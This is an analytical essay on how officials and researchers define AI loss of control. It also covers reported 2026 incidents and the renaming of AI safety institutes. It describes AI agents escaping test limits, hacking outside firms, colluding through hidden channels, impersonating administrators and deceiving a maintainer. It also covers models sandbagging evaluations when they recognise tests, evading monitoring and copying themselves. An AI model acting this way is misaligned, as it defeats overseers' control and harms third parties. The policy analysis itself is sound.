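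Sceptics say that AI systems will never acquire all the abilities they would need to escape human control. A system would have to combine these abilities over a long period in the real world, and models in laboratories usually failed in basic ways or were detected. They couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues agreed that existing systems fell well short, but replied that the length of the tasks agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

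Their assessment of existing systems was soon out of date. By September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, which would require considerably more. Still, the events of that year make it hard to maintain an objection based on what AI systems will "never" do.

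Training can give an AI system goals that nobody intended in two main ways. In goal misspecification, developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal from it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

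An agent that walks to the wrong part of a video game is very different from one that resists shutdown, and critics can fairly say that researchers had to set up the more alarming experiments on purpose. Training with human feedback has also made models better behaved in some respects. In the first edition, Bengio credited it with greatly reducing offensive outputs.

The reply is that good behaviour under observation may not last. People find it harder to judge an AI system's work when the work is more complex, and there is some evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit mistakes in the feedback they receive. Bengio compares this to scolding a dog for jumping on the sofa, which may teach it to stay off altogether or only when its owner is at home. An AI system that can tell when people are watching could likewise learn to behave well only then, though Bengio added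 that experiments had not yet shown how likely this was.

The first edition also contained a mathematical argument that the second leaves out. An overseer who could interfere makes most goals harder to achieve, so a sufficiently capable system with a randomly chosen goal will usually have a reason to avoid oversight. Even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so after someone has switched it off. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the goal is random, because developers put great effort into deciding which goals a system learns. Bengio acknowledged this, and he and his colleagues were probably right to rely on experiments instead.

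The argument for the other half of the premise, that someone might give up control deliberately, is much simpler. The first edition mentions a founding figure of modern machine learning who thinks humanity should not resist being succeeded by AI. Nobody knows how many people would act on such views, or whether they could get a capable enough system.

Developers rely heavily on tests to oversee their models, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning about whether the task was a test and whether to do badly on purpose. In other experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Penalising this behaviour reduces it but doesn't eliminate it, and can teach models to produce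 outputs that evade monitoring. At the launch of the second edition, Bengio told Transformer that several such concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

Some experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour anyway. Bengio pointed out that some advances in AI would help people oversee other AI systems, and that every improvement in safeguards raises the capability a system needs to escape them. This is a good objection, since it is easy to assume that AI will get more powerful while everything around it stays the same.

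But the objection holds only if safeguards improve at least as fast as the systems they are meant to contain. Bengio and colleagues describe aligning AI with human intentions as an open scientific problem and containing misaligned systems as a young field of study. The UN panel found that safeguards were not advancing as fast as capabilities. It also left open whether safeguards designed today would work against agents that could understand and plan around them. Laboratory evidence can't settle that question, because it includes only the deceptions that researchers noticed.

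Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI's deployment environment that affect the danger: how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to create new servers for itself, which a customer service chatbot normally can't do.

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies and governments will be under pressure to loosen limits on AI that slow them down or cost money, because they expect lasting advantages from adopting it early. This is their reply to the obvious objection that people could keep AI away from power grids and banks until they trust it. They support this premise mostly by reasoning about incentives, with little of the experimental detail that supports the other three. Governments could do more about this pressure than about the problems in the other premises, because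 they can make rules on access and permissions without first solving any scientific problem. Those rules would sacrifice some of the benefits of using AI in the places they cover.

All four premises have to hold for the same system at the same time. If each had an independent, even chance of being true, the probability of all four would be one in sixteen. These numbers are only an illustration, since Bengio and colleagues don't give any. But the premises aren't independent. More capable systems are harder to oversee, and the competition that speeds up development also encourages companies to deploy early and spend less on safeguards. With the same even chances, the combined probability would therefore be higher than one in sixteen, perhaps much higher. The official conclusion is only that control *could* be lost, which is fairly easy to support.

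### Which premises each text includes

The second edition covers all four premises. In the first edition, Bengio named two key requirements: much greater capabilities and their use against human control. He mentioned deployment and safeguards mainly as factors in how capable a system would have to be. In the interim report, he gave more weight to the fourth premise, treating the pressure to hand decisions to AI as one of the main causes of loss of control.

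Executive Order 14110 included the first premise and part of the third. It covered models that could easily be made dangerous. Paul Scharre of CNAS explained that people could often train away a company's safeguards for a few hundred dollars. The clause on evading human control doesn't specify why a model would do so or where it would be running. Leaving this out was sensible enough, since the order used the definition to decide which companies had to report to the government, and officials would want to know about such a model whatever it was for.

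The EU code combines the first two premises in a single list, which includes both things a model might be able to do (self-replication and deception) and tendencies it might have (misalignment and power-seeking). The definition omits deployment, as expected in a chapter that applies only to models. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code elsewhere requires companies to consider a model's "affordances", roughly the tools and access available to it.

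The House of Lords Library touches on all four premises in a few paragraphs. It explains misalignment with a study in which models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail in a simulated company. It also quotes McCallum's warning, which is mostly about the first premise. He said that AI might never "mean" us harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility that it could cause harm. This is compatible with the second premise, which requires an unintended goal but no malice.

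Rough gives the shortest version, writing that some people argue a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence if it did not share human values. She combines the first two premises and makes the first much stronger than necessary, since Bengio and colleagues never say that a system must surpass humans in general before people can lose control of it. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible could reject Rough's version but would still have to answer theirs.

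### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Bengio and colleagues distinguish "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people give control away by relying on AI too much. In the first edition, Bengio wrote that people might stop overseeing a system's decisions because they trust it too much, because its decisions are too fast or complicated to follow, or because competitors might gain an advantage by delegating more. He also mentioned a related distinction between sudden, "decisive" scenarios and gradual, "accumulative" ones.

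The first distinction is about whether the AI works against people, and the second is about how quickly people lose control. They are easy to confuse because most people imagine a sudden rebellion or a slow surrender. But a misaligned agent could take years to undermine control if it collected permissions one at a time, and a government at war might hand its targeting decisions to an AI system within a week because its officers could no longer keep up with the enemy.

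Two studies offer some evidence of how gradual surrender might begin. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it. These studies show that individuals can become worse at checking AI or working without it, but not that a whole institution would be unable to recover. Bengio had noted a year earlier that researchers had studied passive scenarios particularly little.

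Bengio and colleagues placed both studies in a chapter on human autonomy and restricted the chapter on loss of control to active scenarios. That keeps the second chapter focused, but officials who read only that chapter may look for the wrong remedies. An off switch and an emergency team are useful against an agent that is attacking its operators, but they do very little for an organisation whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI. That organisation needs trained staff, written procedures and regular practice at doing the job by hand. It may also lose control without anyone noticing when it happens. The British annex of 2023 had listed this kind of overreliance as one of its routes to catastrophe.

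### Three test cases

*An agent ignores one stop command.* A shipping company uses an AI agent to pay invoices. A manager tells it to stop, but it keeps paying for ten minutes, until an engineer cancels its password. None of the definitions in the scientific report covers this, because regaining control was quick and easy. Under the EU and UN wordings, the answer depends on the word "reliably". One failure in ten thousand commands might be an ordinary fault, but if one in three failed, the company couldn't count on stopping its agent. The American clause would not apply because the agent didn't hide anything. If it had reported that it had stopped but kept paying, that would at least have been a sign of the capability the order described.

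*A ministry can no longer work without its AI.* A pensions ministry has let an AI system decide claims for eight years. The system follows every instruction and pays people correctly. The staff who knew the rules have retired, and none of the remaining staff can tell whether a decision is right. The minister could switch the system off at any time, but millions of pensioners would go unpaid.

The first edition and the Lords briefing would count this as passive loss of control, because nobody is exercising meaningful oversight. The American clause clearly excludes it. The case meets the second edition's requirement that regaining control be extremely costly, but that edition limits its chapter to systems that actively undermine control, which this one has never done. Under the EU wording, a lawyer could argue that the ministry has kept its ability to shut the model down, since the switch works.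 The minister would probably disagree, since the ability is of little practical use if nobody dares to use it. The EU wording doesn't specify whether it means the technical ability or the practical one.

During a test, a model copies itself to another company's server. The copy does no damage there. Engineers find it after fifty minutes and delete it ten minutes later.

Under the 2026 definition this was not a loss of control, because the copy was easy to remove. Under the 2025 definition the answer changed during the incident. For the first fifty minutes nobody knew that the copy existed, so nobody had a clear path to regaining control of it, but afterwards the path was obvious. The UN wording probably does apply, since for most of an hour people could not direct, constrain or stop the copy. The EU code lists self-replication as a source of the risk, so a signatory would have to take the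 event seriously even if it denied that control had been lost.

The engineers would have to decide how to respond before they knew which of these descriptions was right, because at minute fifty they can't tell whether this is the only copy. If there are others, the event might turn out to be irreversible, and the 2026 definition would apply after all. A reporting rule based on that definition would let the company wait until it knew how hard recovery was, when a warning would be least useful to others. Deleting the copy would make no difference under the American clause. If the model had concealed the copying, it would have shown that it could evade oversight, and the original would still have that ability.

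## The AI agent incidents of 2026: loss of control or a failure of security?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted on real computer systems, or tried to deceive real people, in ways that nobody intended. The people running the agents had, for a while, lost control of them in the everyday sense. They had also taken weak precautions, and better security might have kept the agents inside their tests. An official could therefore honestly describe these events as an early loss of control or as poor security. The British government leaned towards the security explanation in September, but twelve weeks later the prime minister was warning about loss of control.

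### The incidents

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, summarised it in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She wrote that in July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face.

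METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack without taking payment from OpenAI. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports that METR found 1,200 agents exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in under a week. They were looking for a way to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had broken out to steal the answers. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, adds that agents reached four other public services in the same test.

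Anthropic had a similar problem. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that agents from both companies hacked into outside firms from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. Members of Congress demanded urgent action. Another OpenAI case became public in early September. Agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks, and in May some had begun posing as one of its administrators. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months.

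The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August according to Cyber Daily, is the fullest official account of any of these events. The institute's staff tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks, over 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

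Most of the nineteen actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are weaker evidence of a pattern than they may seem. The institute cautioned that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions.

### The written statement of 7 September

Three days after Onwurah's letter, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314). The statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), begins with growth, science and medicine and then turns to the incidents. Narayan writes that agents carrying out tasks set by humans "undertook consequential actions beyond what their operators intended".

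Narayan judges the incidents by what the operators intended, so Narayan doesn't have to decide whether any agent disobeyed. That was sensible, because in the British case nobody had told the agents to stay off parts of the internet or to leave real people alone. The term "consequential" is less helpful because it covers both the break-in at Hugging Face and failed attempts.

Narayan next explains that operators gave an agent a task, usually with some details or rules, and left it alone for hours or days. How it went about the task "was decided by the agent alone". This seems a fair way to separate people's choice to delegate from the agent's choice of method. He then lists what agents did across the incidents. They got round technical controls, in one case through a flaw that nobody had known about. They also reached real systems, set up their own channels of communication and tried to get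 people to do things for them. Narayan doesn't say which company's agents did what.

The next sentences are reassuring. All the incidents "arose in testing or development environments", some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some environments were misconfigured, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation and "continued to believe this after reaching the real internet".

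These points are relevant, but the institute's findings weaken them in two ways. It reported that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. It also said it could not be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Narayan may have had a different incident in mind when he wrote about belief, but he doesn't mention the institute's doubt about its own incident.

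The point about testing is also less comforting than it looks, because developers usually have their most capable models in-house before anyone else can use them. One would therefore expect the first serious trouble to appear in an internal test. The AI Security Institute similarly concluded that harm may come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research setting, as well as from people who misuse public models.

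Narayan then argues that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Shortly afterwards, he says the incidents happened because highly capable models "were operating without sufficiently robust controls to contain them". He does not say in that sentence who failed to provide the controls, although one of the bodies that failed to do so was part of the British state.

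Narayan says that if capabilities advance faster than the techniques for securing and controlling AI, "this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". The measures he describes are mostly domestic cyber security programmes. They include £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and for a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. Onwurah had asked whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Narayan doesn't address either question in his statement.

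### Do the two claims about security fit together?

Near the end, Narayan adds that "the organisations affected had met cyber security standards in their jurisdictions". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

The two claims may be about different organisations. Whoever ran the agents would be responsible for good practice, while "the organisations affected" could mean the targets, such as Hugging Face. The claims would then be compatible, because agents let out by a careless operator can still get into a company with respectable defences. Narayan's previous sentence, that the risk "is not confined to those with weak or no defences", supports this reading. But he makes the claim about affected organisations for "each incident", and the targets in the British case included individual people. It's hard to see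 which national standard the maintainer of an open-source project would have met.

He may instead have meant the operators as well, in which case the standards must require less than good practice does. This is quite plausible, because official standards change slowly, and Narayan says that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency, is still developing formal ones for AI agents. He also says that the agency published its practical advice on agents in August. The attack on Hugging Face and the institute's incident both took place in July, so if the August advice is the "existing" good practice he had in mind, the operators could not have followed it, though they could have followed older, more general advice.

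Both claims can be true only if meeting the standards gives an organisation little protection against agents like these. Narayan partly admits this by promising to consider whether the government's cyber security framework needs stronger protections for autonomous AI.

Narayan's "almost certainly" also depends heavily on the word "comprehensive". If an agent gets past the monitoring, anyone can say afterwards that the monitoring was not comprehensive, so the claim is hard to prove wrong. The AI Security Institute wrote more cautiously that purpose-built monitoring "could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner". It also reported that its risky settings had been common practice in the field. In several cases, it said, only alert people had stopped the agent from succeeding, and there was no technical barrier that would reliably hold against a more capable agent.

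Narayan is surely right in the narrow sense that an agent with no internet access can't bother a stranger online. But the institute had allowed access so that it could measure what the models could do in realistic conditions. It now plans to restrict access while keeping as much of that realism as it can.

### The argument over "rogue"

Journalists wrote that the agents "went rogue", a shorter description than that of Narayan, who avoids the word "rogue" altogether. Scientific American used the phrase in its headline, *AI agents went rogue again*. The headline of Dunton (2026), *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, uses the institute's word "unsanctioned", but "went rogue" appears directly underneath.

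Moody objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but is likely to obscure important issues. A rogue employee knows the rules and decides to break them. Calling software rogue suggests that it has a bad character, and readers thinking about the agent's character are less likely to ask what its operators did.

In the British case, the operators had disabled misuse filters, given the agents internet access and given some of them a prompt that wrongly implied there was no legitimate solution. They had not told the agents what was off limits, and nobody was watching the runs live. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. Several news reports gave similar accounts. Country News' *OpenAI Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* blamed the incident on lax testing safeguards, and Jungco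 wrote that the findings do not show agents to be inherently malicious.

Pinsent Masons also mentions commentators who wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. There is little reason to suspect this in the British case, because a state body found the problem in its own systems and published an account that reflected badly on that body.

Even Moody concedes that it's hard to avoid human vocabulary when describing how some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face pressed others to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Officials have the same difficulty. Narayan writes of models that "believe", and the institute describes an agent that tried "to deceive".

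The reply to the objection is that control can fail without anyone or anything intending it. If a forestry crew sets a controlled fire behind a firebreak that is too narrow and the fire jumps it, investigators will rightly blame the crew, but the fire is still out of control. Someone can likewise accept everything Moody says about human choices and still call the incidents a loss of control.

Unlike a fire, the institute's agent kept searching for a way through when its first attempts failed, and one way it found was deception. A firebreak that is wide enough this year will probably be wide enough next year, but a safeguard that works against today's agents may not work against more capable ones.

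"Security failure" and "loss of control" are therefore compatible descriptions, because poor security explains why nothing stopped the agents from getting out of control. Whether an incident officially counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The institute's incident does not meet the strict definition in the 2026 scientific report, because staff regained control quickly and easily once they noticed. It arguably meets the UN panel's definition, because the agents acted over several days before anyone constrained them.

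Cotra took a much graver view than Narayan. Moody quotes her as saying that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought another jump of that size might lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and that they would probably be capable of it within six months. She was describing a feeling, and "halfway" doesn't refer to any defined scale. But she had studied the evidence closely, and she was worried about the next generation of agents, which Narayan's claim about prevention doesn't cover.

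### The letter and the prime minister's statement

In the autumn the British debate moved from escaped agents to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Burnham was still speaking of "risks to national security" in September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 22 September Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, explained the newer worry to general readers and reported that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI saw model training becoming more automated. By 28 September heads of state had issued a joint call for control of frontier models. Brakel (2026), a campaigner, responded to the call in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*.

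On 29 November, the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that developers had begun to rely on existing models to build new ones, and that there were signs this was speeding up progress. They called the eventual extent of this "highly uncertain". They believed, again with high uncertainty, that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further passage, in which the directors say that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

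The next day, Burnham read two passages of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had reported on AI safety two weeks earlier, had asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

Between the two quotations, Burnham added in his own words that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, which made the institute sound more confident than it did in the passages he had read out. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, also published that day, was more guarded and notes that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham didn't mention a possible slowdown in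 his warning about a tipping point.

He offered four principles as the start of an international conversation:

1. Control at every level: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Transparency: developers are open about what they know of the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
3. Independent verification: outside experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories.
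4. AI for good: developers maximise the benefits and keep models away from bad actors.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham wanted the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. It also said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

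Burnham also told the committee that he did not want "to create a sense that all is doom". He wanted to preserve AI as a force for good, and mentioned health research and productivity. Sunak had reassured people in 2023 by calling the worst cases unlikely, whereas Burnham pointed to how much good AI could do, which doesn't reduce the danger.

### What changed in twelve weeks

| | Narayan, 7 September | De Zoete and Burnikell, 29 November, and Burnham, 30 November |
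|---|---|---|
| Cause | Capable agents running without strong enough controls | AI that speeds up the building of AI, so that capabilities may outrun oversight |
| Likelihood | Past incidents almost certainly preventable; future risk conditional | The directors believe it could happen but are highly uncertain; Burnham says the world is approaching a tipping point |
| Time scale | None given | No date; "on the current course" (the directors), "closer in recent months" (Burnham) |
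| Remedy | Mostly cyber security at home, with international cooperation | International agreement on four principles, alongside cyber security at home |

The wording is so similar that it is easy to miss that the later statement treats the risk as more likely. In September the minister, Narayan, wrote that there could be a significant risk *if* capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them. In November de Zoete and Burnikell turned that condition into a cautious forecast, writing that they believed this could happen on the current course.

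The two documents' claims about safeguards are compatible. Good practice might well have stopped the agents of July 2026, even if there is no evidence that it will stop much stronger ones. But anyone reassured by the first claim would have had to give up most of that reassurance on hearing the second.

Some of the letter's reported evidence was not new. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports from the letter that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, that by February it was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Narayan had already told Parliament in September that this length was doubling every five months and that recent models were well ahead of the trend.

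The statement that AI was accelerating its own development was new, and outsiders have little to check it against. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR had published earlier in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had commissioned the assessment, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, and, as Salvaggio points out, was about to sell shares to the public. This makes a good case for Burnham's second and third principles, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

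Burnham's statistic was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and he linked this to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. These attacks involved people misusing AI, so they support spending on cyber defence but provide very little evidence about whether AI will soon build itself. The summer incidents were more relevant to his point, because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test, but the Prime Minister's Office left them out of its announcement.

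The timetable seems slow given the warning. G20 leaders are due to meet under British chairmanship in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown more than fivefold by then. The Straits Times reports that Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit before acting. In the meantime he was relying largely on companies to cooperate, asking them to be transparent and offering the institute's help with independent evaluation.

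## Safety and security: what changed when the institutes were renamed

The British institute whose directors wrote to Burnham was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart also dropped "safety" from its name that June.

Officials seldom define "safety" or "security", but they use the words fairly consistently. "Safety" has covered misuse, malfunctions and social harms such as bias. When Sunak announced the institute in October 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. "Security" suggests an adversary, such as a criminal or a hostile state, and a government with a duty to protect its citizens.

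A door lock that a burglar can pick is a security problem, while one that jams during a fire is a safety problem. A program that wrongly refuses people their benefits is also a safety problem, because nobody is attacking anyone. Loss of control is harder to classify. Operators have to defend against an AI agent that works around them, so security engineers can help a lot, but there may be no person behind the agent to catch or deter.

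### The British announcement

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February 2025, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the change would bring the institute into line with what "most people would expect" it to be doing, though he cited no survey. In an interview that Brooksl reported for the broadcaster ITN, he said he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He also argued that businesses will only use AI if they can trust it. Fortune (2025) compared his tone with that of J. D. Vance, the US vice president, who had warned a summit in Paris that week against being risk-averse.

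Kyle's department gave crime a larger place in the institute's work. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, partly on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier models. The department wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

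Those two claims are consistent only if the institute had never done much on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the same press release that it had focused on security from the start, and the record mostly supports him. AISI (the institute's abbreviation for both its names) had published 25 blog posts before the renaming and, judging by their titles, none was about bias or freedom of speech. eWeek, in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, called the new remit a significant departure from the original one. It did depart significantly from what Sunak had promised, but much less from the work the staff had been doing.

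In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) said where the dropped subjects would go, pointing to his department's work on AI assurance and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias. He didn't say that anyone would test each new frontier model for bias.

Kyle discussed loss of control in Munich, but the press release issued the same day did not mention it. He said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". The examples in the press release were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, all of which involve people misusing AI.

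Ten days later, Kyle took a middle position in both his letter and a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He cited a warning from Bengio's scientific report that risks might come "from the models themselves". A journalist who had only the press release could easily have concluded that the institute was not concerned about machines escaping control.

### The American announcement

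On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) mentions security throughout and uses "safety" only in the institute's old name.

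Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had gone on for too long "under the guise of national security", and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In his next sentence he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called this language somewhat contradictory. Lutnick may have had two sets of standards in mind, but he didn't say which he was dropping.

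CAISI's tasks include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and running unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also has two jobs that Kyle did not give the British institute. The first is to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and check the adversaries' systems for back doors and foreign influence. The second is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce mentions neither bias nor loss of control. The closest it comes is a reference to covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems.

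Whether CAISI's remit covers loss of control depends largely on the word "demonstrable". In June 2025 an official could have left it out on the grounds that nobody had demonstrated it outside a laboratory. The incidents of 2026 make that argument much weaker. Because the list of risks begins with "such as", CAISI could probably study loss of control without any change to its remit.

Some governments kept the word "safety". Canada was already using it in 2024, and Australia chose it for a new institute after both renamings. In May 2026 the Australian AI Safety Institute and the British AI Security Institute agreed, despite their different names, to share research findings and work together on testing methods.

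However, the international network that links these bodies has dropped "safety" from its name without adding "security". It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By February 2026 it was calling itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### What the institutes published afterwards

If the new name had changed the British institute's work, its publications should focus more on crime and weapons and less on loss of control and social harms. The table roughly sorts AISI's blog posts up to late October 2026 by title and summary, though several posts could fit in more than one row.

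| Main subject | Before the renaming (25 posts) | After the renaming (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and human oversight | 2 | 18 |
| Cyber | 1 | 8 |
| Social effects | 2 | 7 |
| Crime, including fraud and child abuse | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2 |
| Methods, safeguards, partnerships and other news | 19 | 34 |

Since it was renamed, the institute has written more about AI that evades control than about any other danger, although the word "security" suggests a focus on human enemies. Its staff have tested whether models would sabotage safety research and whether agents can break out of the closed environments meant to contain them. They have also continued to study social effects, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people and how much it raises productivity at work. The institute published no posts on bias before or after the renaming.

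The count is imperfect because it gives a short announcement the same weight as a long study. It also probably understates the work on chemistry and biology, which were the subject of only two posts, because a dangerous finding about biology is less likely to reach a public blog than one about chatbots and voters. The growth in posts about control may have little to do with the name change, because agents became far more capable over the same period and gave researchers more to study.

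CAISI's joint work with the British institute fits its announcement more closely. In late 2024 the two bodies tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In July 2026 they assessed how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could hack, and found it less capable than the leading closed American models. These are only a few examples, but the Kimi K3 assessment is what one would expect from Lutnick's statement.

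### How the British institute states a finding

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. The report describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research" and has a chapter each on loss of control and social effects. It also describes a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", which is far stronger language than anything in the press release that announced the institute's new name.

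The institute's passage on self-replication is fairly typical in giving a finding along with its conditions and limits. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on a set of tests, while two models from 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Staff used 11 of the 20 tests available, all of them simplified versions of steps such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. The institute said that the models struggled with the later steps and were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and that it had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

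This is careful, but the institute's definition of self-replication could mislead. It defines self-replication as copying that nobody has explicitly asked for, whereas the tests measure what a model can do when given the task. A reader who saw the definition beside the 60 percent figure might think that models were trying to escape more than half the time.

In biology, the institute found that people without expertise who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. It gave a range of uncertainty, 2.8 to 7.9, but not the success rate of either group, which ministers would presumably want to know. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the result would mean that about 54 percent of the AI group had. If only 1 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the figure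 for the AI group would be less than 5 percent.

The institute also warned that its overview was a snapshot. It had reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks, but by April 2026 a model had completed an entire simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from a much harder simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, and an older model never did. The main caveat, which the institute gave in the introduction, is that staff had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

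*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from the technical report. No people were defending the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. On the other hand, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

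Little of this fits in a headline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The five hours in Constantin's (2026) headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, is about a third of the median time and may come from the fastest run. The article's summary does mention that the safeguards were off.

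### The argument over the security frame

Zero Energy shows the appeal of the security frame. A model either takes over the network or fails to, and people who disagree about almost everything else in AI can accept the result. Bias is harder to test this way because people first have to agree on what counts as fair treatment.

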